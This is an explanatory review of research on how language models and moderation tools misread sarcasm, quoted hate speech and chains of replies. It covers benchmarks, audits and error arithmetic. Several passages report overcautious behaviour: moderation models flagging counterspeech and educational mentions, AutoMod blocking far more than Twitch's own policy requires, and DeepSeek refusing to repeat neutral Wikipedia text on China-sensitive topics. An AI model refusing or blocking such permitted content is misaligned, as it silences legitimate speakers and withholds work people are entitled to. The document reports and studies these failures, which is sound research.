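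A better guide is what the writer has said before. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, used past posts from a political forum where sarcasm is common to summarize each user's ideological leaning, usual topics and way of writing. Adding these summaries to the prompt improved accuracy by between 17.5% and 38.5%, to as much as 74%. Well-chosen political posts helped more than a larger random selection. With such a profile, a judge could tell Nora from the baker. But a profile that states someone's leaning also lets a model guess the side without understanding the post, and that guess will be wrong whenever people depart from their usual views.

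### Sarcasm and disagreement in online debates

Ghosh and colleagues did some of the early research on sarcasm together with agreement and disagreement. They used about 10,000 pairs of consecutive messages from the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of forum debates on subjects such as evolution, abortion, gun control and gay marriage. Crowd workers had rated each reply from −5 (strong disagreement with the previous message) to 5 (strong agreement), and had separately marked whether it was sarcastic. The researchers counted ratings of −2 or below as disagreement, 2 or above as agreement, and anything else as neither.

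Workers marked sarcasm in 57% of the replies that disagreed, 33% of those that agreed and 44% of the rest. Sarcasm is therefore only weak evidence of disagreement.

The researchers then tested whether learning about sarcasm helps a program recognize agreement and disagreement. They tried three kinds of program: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the text; an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in order; and the language model BERT. The logistic regression received extra features that often mark sarcasm, such as exaggeration, repeated punctuation and tag questions like "are you?". The two neural networks learned both tasks at once, using one shared representation of the text to predict the relation between the messages and the presence of sarcasm. In the best versions, training minimized

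total loss = sum over the two tasks of [task loss / (2σ²) + log σ²]

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are and σ² is the program's own estimate of how noisy each task is. A noisier task counts for less, and the logarithm stops the program from ignoring a task by declaring it infinitely noisy.

| Program | Relation task alone | With sarcasm added |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.5 | 56.4 |
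| LSTM | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| BERT | 62.2 | 65.3 |

The scores are micro-F1, which here equals the percentage of correct answers. All three gains are statistically significant, but BERT's amounts to only about 31 more correct answers on the 999 test pairs. Agreement remained the hardest relation to recognize, with an F1 score of 44.6 for the improved BERT, compared with 66.2 for disagreement. Training on about 3,500 more examples of sarcasm made almost no further difference.

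The gain does not show that the programs learned to reverse literal meanings, because a program could improve just by learning that sarcasm usually comes with disagreement. Among replies that took a side, 88% of the sarcastic ones disagreed with the previous message, compared with 73% of the non-sarcastic ones. Some of the errors fit this explanation. In one pair, a person asks whether a third user just says the opposite of everything someone else says, and the reply jokes that it is fine to use that someone as a "180 compass". The crowd workers' ratings put this reply in the "neither" group, but all the neural networks that Ghosh and colleagues checked on it predicted disagreement. The successes they describe in detail are all replies that the simpler programs had labeled "neither", so they are examples of detecting a missed stance rather than correcting a reversed one.

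### Tests of more recent models

Few recent tests measure whether missing sarcasm or irony leads a model to misjudge which side the writer is on. Li and colleagues did not separate sarcasm from other difficulties when they counted errors on the Weibo benchmark. The closest test is ContentBench, a set of 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026). Models sorted the posts into sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral questions and statements about procedure. Every sarcastic post appears to praise a paper, so a model that labels one as genuine praise has reversed the post's stance.

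In one of these posts, the writer claims to be "deeply impressed" by a trial in which mindfulness before exams raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100, and calls this exactly the sort of robust impact the field needs. Only 11 of the 59 models Haman tested recognized the sarcasm. The other 48 labeled the post genuine praise.

On a balanced set of 500 posts, the models recognized an average of 52% of the sarcastic ones, compared with 93% to 96% for each of the other categories. A quarter of the models recognized 14% or less of the sarcastic posts, and another quarter recognized at least 92.5%. Haman also assembled 500 harder sarcastic posts, all of which GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized all of them, and GPT-5 Mini recognized 99%. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, recognized 4%.

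Inexpensive models could already handle this sort of sarcasm well when Haman ran these tests in September 2025. But the posts are easier than real ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and Haman kept only those on which these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed. The instructions listed sarcastic critique as a possible answer, which prompted the tested models to look for it. All the sarcasm also has the same form, exaggerated praise for weak evidence. The results do not show how the tested models would treat someone who sincerely admires a weak paper.

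Scores are much lower on real debates. *SEVADE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on four collections of texts that people had labeled as sarcastic or not. GPT-5's accuracy was 70.3% and 74.9% on two collections of forum debates, and averaged 72.1% over all four. The paper's own system averaged 78.1%. In that system, several copies of GPT-4o look for different signs of sarcasm, such as exaggeration or a conflict with common sense, and a small trained classifier then decides from their combined reasoning.

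That system's most common error was to classify text as sarcastic when its reference label was "not sarcastic". In the paper's example, a debater asks, "Do you mean someone who was wrong?", and says that the other person has failed to show where Newton found empirical evidence of God. Two of the copies interpreted the question as mockery and rated the sarcasm at 0.8 out of 1. Another rated it at 0.2 because such bluntness is normal in a debate, but the system still classified the text as sarcastic. The mistake would not change the debater's side, since the message challenges the claim about Newton whether or not it is sarcastic. A model that detects sarcasm with 70% accuracy therefore does not necessarily put 30% of the speakers on the wrong side.

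Hearing a speaker's voice may make a model worse at judging sarcasm. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested audio models on English and Mandarin recordings. Adding the audio made the models mistake more sincere speech for sarcasm without helping them detect more real sarcasm. The models associated sarcasm with a high pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic speakers in the recordings did not sound like that. Changing only the pitch and pauses made the models call up to 60% of sincere utterances sarcastic. An AI judge listening to a spoken debate could therefore misread a speaker because of how they talk.

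One possible remedy is to rewrite sarcastic passages in plain language before a model uses them. *Reading with Intent* (2025) tested this on passages that models consulted to answer factual questions. When the passages were sarcastic but accurate, rewriting them improved performance by 2.8% on average, restoring it to the level for passages without sarcasm. This method is risky in a dispute because the rewriter must first work out what the writer meant. If it gets this wrong, the judge receives a clear statement of the wrong position, with no sign that the original was sarcastic.

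### How people read sarcasm

People have trouble with sarcasm too. In *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 for sarcasm and 0.56 for stance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Crowd workers in the Internet Argument Corpus agreed about as often, with a median of 0.5.

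The Arabic annotators agreed unanimously about sarcasm on 80% of the tweets, but that figure overstates how well they agreed on which ones were sarcastic. Assuming that sarcasm was the rarer label, the two agreement figures together imply that they marked only about one tweet in six as sarcastic, so most of the unanimous tweets must have been plainly sincere. The figures also imply that the annotators disagreed on at least about twice as many tweets as all three called sarcastic.

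The annotators disagreed about the stance of 369 tweets. In about two-thirds of these disputes, someone chose "none", meaning that the tweet took no side. On the other 125 tweets, or one in eight of the whole set, one annotator chose "favor" and another chose "against". Sarcasm was probably not the only cause, but people clearly read the same tweet as taking opposite sides fairly often.

The preceding message can make a large difference. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a reply says that taking responsibility for one's own safety is certainly a "sissy" thing to do. It is evidently mocking someone who said they wouldn't own a gun for self-defense because they were not "that big of a sissy". Without that remark, the reply could be read as contempt for people who worry about safety. The annotators of the Weibo benchmark, who saw whole conversations, agreed more, but they were language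 researchers and not crowd workers, so context may not be the only reason.

Shared context does not always help, because people bring their own opinions to it. *MITRE at SemEval-2016 Task 6* (2016) notes that readers often use personal experience to understand sarcasm and irony. Stephen Colbert parodied a conservative commentator on the American comedy show *The Colbert Report*. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed clips of the show to 332 people and asked what they thought Colbert believed. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the participants were college students, and both liberals and conservatives thought Colbert was on their side.

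The groups found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. Mother Jones' *Conservatives Think Colbert Is Serious* reflects the popular interpretation that conservative viewers had missed the joke. LaMarre rejected this in an interview with WNYC Studios. She said that conservatives understood the show was satire and that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but believed that his real target was liberal thinking.

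If she is right, these viewers recognized the irony and still put the speaker on the wrong side. A test that measures only sarcasm detection would count their answers as correct. Their mistake resembles that of a model that relies on common opinion, because both start from a view they treat as sensible and attribute it to the speaker.

### What disputed labels do to a score

When people disagree about what a text means, a model can lose points for a reasonable interpretation. The agreement figures for the Arabic tweets imply that two annotators chosen at random gave a tweet the same stance label about 74% of the time and the same sarcasm label about 87%. A model that read stance as well as a typical annotator would therefore score only about 74% against another annotator's labels. It might do somewhat better against the published labels, because a fourth annotator settled the disputes, but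 a perfect score would partly reflect luck or knowledge of that annotator's habits.

This makes GPT-5's results on forum debates hard to interpret. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 70.1% and 76.6% on the same two collections after training on part of each, about the same as GPT-5's 70.3% and 74.9%. The two models probably do not understand sarcasm equally well. RoBERTa may have learned what these annotators tended to call sarcastic, while GPT-5 had only its general knowledge of the language. Some of GPT-5's errors are probably misreadings and others defensible disagreements with the annotators, but the score alone is not enough to tell how many there are of each.

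Researchers sometimes doubt the labels. *Commander-GPT* (2025), a study of sarcasm in posts with images, describes the caption "protein pizza coming soon!" as mocking food trends, although its reference label is "non-sarcastic". Haman avoided this problem by removing every disputed text, but that leaves only the clear cases. A score of 99% on those is weak evidence of accuracy on the messages most likely to cause trouble in a real dispute.

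Some datasets instead keep every annotator's answer. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses several, including two on irony or sarcasm. MultiPICo records whether each annotator found a reply ironic, along with their age, gender, ethnicity and nationality. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has ratings from 1 to 6. The study converts these to yes or no by counting 4 and above as sarcastic, so a 3 and a 4 become opposite answers. With individual answers, researchers can check whether a model errs mainly on texts that also divide people, or whether its answers on those texts consistently match one group's. They still can't tell which reading is right without asking the writer.

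## Quoted words and automated moderation

People who object to an insult often have to repeat it. Suppose a resident writes "Cyclists are vermin" on a neighborhood forum, and Nora replies, "Calling cyclists vermin is a disgusting way to talk about your neighbors." A filter that deletes every message containing both "cyclists" and "vermin" removes both posts, even though Nora mentions the word only to object to the insult.

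Replies like Nora's are called counterspeech when they answer or condemn hateful speech. Gligorić and colleagues also apply the term to replies that correct misinformation. Most hate speech policies protect people attacked for characteristics such as religion, ethnicity or disability, so they would not normally protect cyclists. But moderation software faces the same problem with real slurs.

### How to recognize a mention

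Quotation marks are the most obvious cue that a writer is quoting words rather than endorsing them. Other cues are words that introduce someone else's speech ("calling", "the claim that"), a judgment on the quoted words ("is disgusting") and a request to stop. Some counterspeech has few of these. In one example from Gligorić and colleagues, a person complains that schools force-feed children Islam. Someone replies by asking what "being forced fed" means, without putting the phrase in quotation marks, and says they have seen nothing like it.

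A moderation system has to identify both whose words it is reading and what the writer thinks of them, because people also quote things they agree with. If Karl wrote, "'Cyclists are vermin.' Finally, someone said it," he would be correctly quoting someone else's insult while endorsing it.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests these cues with 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English in Roman letters. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur. One pair translates as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong." A program that flags every slur gets half of the sentences right. The best of five simple programs, none of them a large language model, got both sentences right in 82% of the pairs, mostly by learning words such as *galat* ("wrong"). When the training data also included misogyny without slurs, the best program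 wrongly flagged 32% of the condemning sentences.

A large language model labeled every sentence correctly, but it had already seen the design of the test. Some of the test's labels are also doubtful. It labels "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic, although a witness reporting abuse could say the same thing. The model marked as borderline two groups of sentences that report a slur without condemning it.

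### Testing and teaching the distinction

In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues ran the first experiment to measure the effect of confusing use with mention on the moderation of counterspeech. They used 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, came from social media users and recruited participants. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words, so a system that reacts to particular phrases would often find the same ones in both.

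The researchers gave models two tasks. One was to decide whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. The other was to decide, as a moderation system would, whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation.

| | Counterspeech mistaken for use | Use mistaken for mention | Counterspeech flagged as harmful | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hate speech | 20.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
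| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate speech | 6.8% | 20.0% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 23.4% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | 8.1% | 49.8% | 22.1% | 13.9% |

GPT-4 mistook a fifth of the replies to hate speech for hateful use but flagged fewer than a tenth as hate speech. Across both topics, it was more likely to flag replies it had mistaken for use (15.8%) than those it had correctly recognized as mentions (4.5%). This does not prove that one error caused the other, because an unclear reply could cause both.

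Older moderation tools did worse. When the researchers used the toxicity score of Perspective, a widely used service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, it flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech and missed 37% of the hate speech.

GPT-4's errors depended heavily on the subject. It flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people but only 0.8% of those defending migrants. The replies it wrongly flagged as misinformation more often contained words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA", while those it got right more often contained openly critical words such as "fake" and "lying". It was therefore more likely to mistake a calm correction for misinformation than an angry one.

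GPT-4 flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25%) than when they did not (10%). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use exact quotations for more extreme language. Replies to hate speech showed the same pattern, at 29% and 7%, but those percentages represent only two of seven replies with quotation marks and six of 83 without.

The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention through its prompt. They defined the two terms and instructed the model that mentioning hateful or false language does not make a text hateful or false. They also added worked examples and told the model to reason step by step, deciding between use and mention before judging the text.

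| Prompt | Replies flagged as hate speech | Hate speech caught | Replies flagged as misinformation | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Definition and instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt prevented 83% of the false alarms about hate speech and 59% of those about misinformation, but it also caught slightly less of the harmful content. The hate speech result is based on few cases, since the reported changes fit a drop from 23 wrongly flagged replies to 4. The study did not test step-by-step reasoning alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning rather than the lesson about use and mention.

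### HateCheck, from 2020 to 2026

*HateCheck*, the most widely used test of this problem, is older than the experiment. For it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate and asked what moderation systems get wrong. Several brought up counterspeech. One said that people quote someone to call them out, "but that will get picked up by the system."

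HateCheck contains 3,728 short test items in 29 categories. In one category, 173 items quote hate speech to denounce it, for example by calling statements like "[group] are scum" deeply hurtful. Another 141 items refer to hate speech without quoting a full statement, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." None of these items is hateful, so a system's accuracy on them is the share it does not flag as hateful.

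In 2020, Perspective left unflagged only 15.6% of the counterspeech items that quoted hate speech. Two systems based on BERT left 26.6% and 32.9% unflagged. A commercial filter called SiftNinja left 79.8% unflagged, but it rarely flagged anything. It caught only 7.9% of items that openly express hatred of a group, so its high score on counterspeech is weak evidence that it could recognize a quotation.

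The effect of a more detailed definition of hate speech varies by model. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small language models on HateCheck and two other collections, varying the level of detail of the definitions in the prompts. More detailed definitions helped the models catch more hate speech in some cases and mainly reduced false alarms in others.

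Newer models do far better than the systems from 2020. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports HateCheck runs from September 2026 on four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful items and on harmless ones. The study gives a separate result on the quoting items only for MiniMax, which wrongly flagged 27 of the 173, or 16%.

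Those 27 errors lower MiniMax's balanced accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points, because HateCheck has 1,165 harmless items. A developer who looked only at the overall score could miss a serious weakness with counterspeech. The test has also been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen it during training. Its items are easier than a long post that condemns a slur several sentences after quoting it, because they average about nine words and usually have the quotation and the condemnation in the same sentence.

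HateCheck also leaves out people who quote hatred to spread it, though it includes people who quote it to condemn it. A system that let through anything in quotation marks would do well on the counterspeech items but would also let through Karl's approving quotation about cyclists.

### Audits of moderation systems

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of moderation tools that websites use. In 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. On HateXplain, a collection of posts with much openly offensive language, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of harmless posts. On ToxiGen, where most of the hate speech is indirect, Jigsaw's Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless posts but missed 75% of the hateful ones.

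The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a service's decision. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often made the services more likely to label harmless posts as hate speech, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" made them less likely to label hateful posts that way. The services were responding to words that are common in hate speech but also appear in counterspeech.

Two of the researchers also examined a sample of 928 false alarms by hand. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of them, depending on the service. This share also depends on how much counterspeech the collections contain, so it isn't the rate at which the services flag counterspeech. Neutral or descriptive statements about a group made up a larger share of the false alarms for every service, so mistaking mention for use is only part of a broader tendency to react to sensitive words.

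Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found the same tendency in AutoMod, the chat moderation tool on the live-streaming platform Twitch. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments to channels that only they could view. With its hate speech filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments overall. It let through 94% of the comments in one collection of indirect hate speech.

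The researchers next took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all of them. This was correct, since the messages were hateful with or without slurs. The test therefore shows that a slur was enough to trigger the filter, but not that AutoMod would block someone condemning the slur.

In a further test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, for instance in an educational or empowering context. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a more lenient one. Twitch's own guidelines allow some sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear, so AutoMod was stricter than the policy it was meant to enforce. The test used few phrases and did not report counterspeech separately, but a filter that blocks nearly every educational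 mention would probably also block an angry reply that quotes an insult.

Together, these errors can distort a conversation. Suppose one person insinuates something hateful about an ethnic group without using a slur, and another replies, "You mean they're [slur], and that's a vile thing to believe." A filter like AutoMod would probably leave the first message and remove the reply. Anyone who reads the chat later, including a model asked to summarize it, would see the hateful message and no objection.

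AutoMod also seems to judge each message on its own. Of 100 hateful messages, it blocked the same 35 whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones. This is weak evidence, because unrelated harmless messages should not make hateful ones acceptable. A better test would send the same quotation twice, once after a post that the quotation condemns and once after a post that it supports.

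Hate speech is rare in real posts, which makes automatic decisions even harder. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later.

The researchers also tried automatic classifiers on the tweets. GPT-5.1 found most of the hate speech but flagged so many harmless tweets that most of its flags were wrong. The other classifiers had similar trade-offs. Some of their errors were on tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, but ordinary offensive language caused more.

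False alarms dominate because hateful tweets are rare. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would catch 261 hateful tweets and flag 997 harmless ones. Almost four in five of its alarms would be wrong. A classifier that does very well on a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts could therefore still remove more legitimate posts than hateful ones.

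### Misreading or a strict rule?

A system may understand counterspeech and still remove it. When MiniMax flagged the HateCheck quotations, its explanations identified them as quotations. One described the text as repeating a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation." If these explanations reflect how the model reached its decisions, it recognized that the words were someone else's and applied a strict rule against repeating slurs, rather than misreading which side the text supported.

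Wang and Song had not asked for such a rule. Their main prompt told the models to label texts "hateful" or "non-hateful" and gave no definition of hate speech. In another trial, they added HateCheck's definition, which lists protected groups but does not mention immigrants. Hy4 Preview then missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. It still identified the statements as hostile, so the new errors came from the added definition.

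Company policy can also make a model avoid words it understands. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat neutral Wikipedia text. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, but DeepSeek refused much more often when the text concerned topics sensitive in China. Repeating an encyclopedia entry does not express support for anything, so these refusals are better evidence of restrictions on subjects than of misread stances.

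How to fix these errors depends on their cause. A model that has misread a post may need more context or a better explanation of how quotation works, but if the model is applying too strict a rule, someone has to change the rule. To find out which is the case, developers can ask the model whose words the post contains and whether the writer supports them before it decides whether to remove the post. They can then compare those answers with the decision, much as Gligorić and colleagues compared their two tasks.

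Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are turning to large language models as Perspective is phased out. These models can apply a policy written in ordinary language, so a platform can in principle add an exception for counterspeech without training a new classifier.

Chance and Chang tested how well this works for reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. The speakers use these words rather than mention them, but a system that reacts to the words alone will make the same mistake it makes with mentions. Annotators from the affected communities read 300 posts containing one of three slurs and judged whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that the writer belonged to the group. A moderation system given only the post usually cannot determine whether the writer does.

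The study compared eight language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and several built for moderation, with the annotators. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lowest for a slur reclaimed by Black speakers. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use. But its developers designed it mainly to judge conversations with chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to treat its label "harmful request" as "derogatory". Most of the models are also a few generations old.

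The original policy for Google's ShieldGemma explicitly prohibited racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added an exception for reclaimed language, the model's average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed slurs and by 6 points for derogatory ones, so the exception also made the model more lenient toward abuse. In other models, the added definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions. These models repeated terms from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", sometimes while still giving the wrong label.

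People make these mistakes even when the policy contains the right exception. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled on such a case in 2021. An Indigenous artist in North America had posted a picture of a beaded belt titled "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", a phrase associated with the forced assimilation of Indigenous children. The artwork commemorated children who had died at a residential school in Canada. Meta's automated system flagged the post, and two human reviewers in turn judged it to be hate speech, although Meta's policy allowed people to quote hate speech to condemn it. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case.

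The Board also overturned the removal of a satirical meme about the Armenian genocide. The meme showed a sweating figure with a Turkish flag for a face, unable to choose between a button calling the genocide a lie and another saying that the Armenians deserved it. Most Board members thought it mocked the Turkish government's position, but a minority thought the author's purpose was unclear. An exception for condemnation helps with satire and sarcasm only if the reader recognizes that the writer is condemning something.

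### The cost of each mistake

Removing counterspeech punishes the person who objected and can leave the original abuse unanswered. But leaving hate speech online exposes more people to it, and abusers could exploit an exception for quotations. Someone could post a slur and add "not my words", or quote a hateful speech at length with one sentence of faint disapproval. Gligorić and colleagues warn that a more lenient approach could let harmful content spread in the form of counterspeech, and that people sometimes use counterspeech to harass their political opponents.

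A moderator who is unsure how to read a post can compare the expected costs. If *p* is the probability that the post is abusive, removing it is the better choice when

*p* × cost of leaving abuse online > (1 − *p*) × cost of removing a legitimate post

If leaving abuse online is twice as harmful as removing a legitimate post, the moderator should remove anything with more than a one-in-three chance of being abusive. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one in two.

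With GPT-4, the full prompt saved about 7.3 of every 100 counterspeech replies from removal but let through about 2.4 more of every 100 hateful posts. If a platform has equal numbers of each, that is a good trade unless leaving up a hateful post is more than three times as harmful as removing a reply. If hateful posts were three times as common as counterspeech replies, the prompt would let through about as many additional hateful posts as it saved replies.

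These numbers come from clear examples of counterspeech and don't cover attempts to disguise abuse as quotation. Once abusers learned about the exception, they could change how they write, and the prompt might then let through much more hate speech. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

Platforms can reduce both problems by not automating every decision. Hartmann and colleagues list milder measures, such as warning labels, temporary holds and leaving a post out of recommendations. A person can also review uncertain cases alongside the rest of the conversation. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested were too inaccurate to remove posts on their own, but they were good at ranking them. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones, so reviewers could find many hateful tweets without reading every tweet.

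In a simulation based on Twitter's reported number of moderators, this kind of review prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's global revenue. Reviewers would still make mistakes, as they did with the artist's belt, but they could check what a reply was answering before deciding whether its author meant the words in it.

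## Replies to replies and negated claims

In a chain of rebuttals like Nora and Karl's, each reply takes the opposite side from the message it attacks. The same idea extends to longer exchanges that also contain support, which form a tree with the main claim at the top and each reply attached to the message it answers. Each link is +1 if the reply supports the message above it and −1 if it attacks it. A reply's stance toward the main claim is the product of the links on the path between them.

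In the Mill Street dispute, suppose a third resident, Priya, replies to Nora's message about the library car park: "I counted 40 free spaces there last Saturday."

| Link | Sign |
|---|---|
| Karl's complaint about parking attacks the closure | −1 |
| Nora's point about the library attacks Karl's complaint | −1 |
| Priya's count supports Nora's point | +1 |

The product is (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1, so Priya's count supports the closure. If she had found the car park full, the last sign and the product would both be −1.

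Real disputes can be much larger. For *Determining Relative Argument Specificity and Stance for Complex Argumentative Structures*, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2019) collected 741 argument trees from Kialo, a website where users post claims for or against other claims. Only 7,618 of the 95,312 claims respond directly to a main claim. In a tree about whether people would like to live in the world of Harry Potter, one claim is that magic increases the capacity for harm. The reply that magic also makes defense easier opposes that claim, so it indirectly supports living there.

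### Where the rule fails

A reply can attack the reasoning between two statements without denying either of them. Suppose Karl argues that shops lost money when Station Road closed last year, so closing Mill Street will hurt shops too. Tom replies that Station Road closed because of a flood, which kept everyone at home. Tom accepts that the shops lost money, and he hasn't said whether closing Mill Street will hurt shops, which it still could for other reasons. The sign rule multiplies the negative signs of the two attacks and counts Tom's reply as support for closing Mill Street. The reply removes a reason against closing it, but Tom may still oppose the closure.

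Some annotation schemes separately mark an attack on the support link between two propositions. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, uses the notation A(p3, S(p1, p2)) when p3 attacks the support that p1 gives p2. The annotator also draws an arrow from p3 to the link itself, which isn't possible in a tree that connects only whole messages.

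The rule can also fail when a speaker concedes a point. Karl might write, "Fine, the library car park is half empty, but nobody will carry a week's shopping that far." The first half supports Nora's point, so the rule gives it +1. A judge that relied on the first half would conclude that Karl supports the closure, when he still opposes it.

A thread in *MT2-CSD* (2025), a dataset of online conversations, combines both difficulties. After a SpaceX rocket explodes, one person calls the test a success because it produced data. Another objects that the company wanted a trip around the globe. A third repeats that objection almost word for word, but then says that the main goal was to learn and that the test achieved it. The third person accepts that the company wanted the trip but denies that this makes the test a failure. A judge that relied on the repeated words would mistake the third person's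 position for the second's.

### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a judge reads each link correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and every error reverses a sign. Let P(k) be the probability that it has the right side after *k* links. It can get there by being right so far and reading the next link correctly, or by being wrong so far and making a second mistake that cancels the first:

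P(k) = p × P(k − 1) + (1 − p) × (1 − P(k − 1))

Rearranging gives 2P(k) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(k − 1) − 1). Each link therefore multiplies the judge's advantage over guessing by 2p − 1. Since P(0) = 1, the result is

P(k) = (1 + (2p − 1)^k) / 2

| Accuracy on each link | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.925 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.705 |
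| 75% | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.531 |

If a judge reads each link in a chain correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads both links of a two-link chain correctly 81% of the time and both incorrectly 1% of the time. Two errors cancel out, so it identifies the right side 82% of the time. On very long chains, it does little better than a coin toss.

These figures are only illustrative, because real errors may be correlated. In an extreme case, a judge that confused the two speakers might misread either every link or none. It would then always be right after two links, because its mistakes would cancel, and right 90% of the time after three. A judge can also overlook a link, or guess a speaker's side from the wording of the last message without following the chain.

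Durmus and colleagues trained a BERT model on Kialo claims and measured how the distance between claims affected its accuracy. It correctly identified the relation for 74.8% of directly linked pairs and 64.1% of all pairs on the same path, where guessing would give about 50%. A version that also read the claims in between, one link at a time, reached 77.5% on direct links and 68.6% on all pairs. Starting from 77.5%, the formula predicts 65% for two links and 58% for three. The 68.6% figure is compatible with these predictions but does not test them, because it mixes all distances. Durmus and colleagues also derived the reference labels for distant pairs from the links between them, so those labels share the sign rule's weaknesses.

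### Longer debates

In most real debates, a judge also has to work out which message each reply answers. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave models numbered lists of arguments with the links removed and asked them to reconstruct the links in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*. The debates came from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of pro and con arguments, and from *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. A link counted as correct only if the model got both arguments and the sign right. The table shows the average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

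| Debates | No worked examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men* | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| DebatePedia | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The models did better on shorter debates. Given one example, they scored 0.71 on the act of the play with 11 arguments, but 0.51 and 0.56 on the acts with 33 and 39. The score combines missed links, invented links and wrong signs, so it does not measure how often a model mistook an attack for support.

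The researchers also asked the models, all of which are now old, to rank the arguments by how well each stood up to the others, and compared the answers with a ranking calculated from the true links. When they shuffled the arguments without changing the links, Llama 3 70B's rankings usually got worse. With three examples, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play and from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models rely on the natural order of a conversation. A forum that sorts replies by popularity could make the arguments harder for models to follow. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, did no better than the strongest of the others on the play and worse than all of them on DebatePedia, where it often broke the required answer format.

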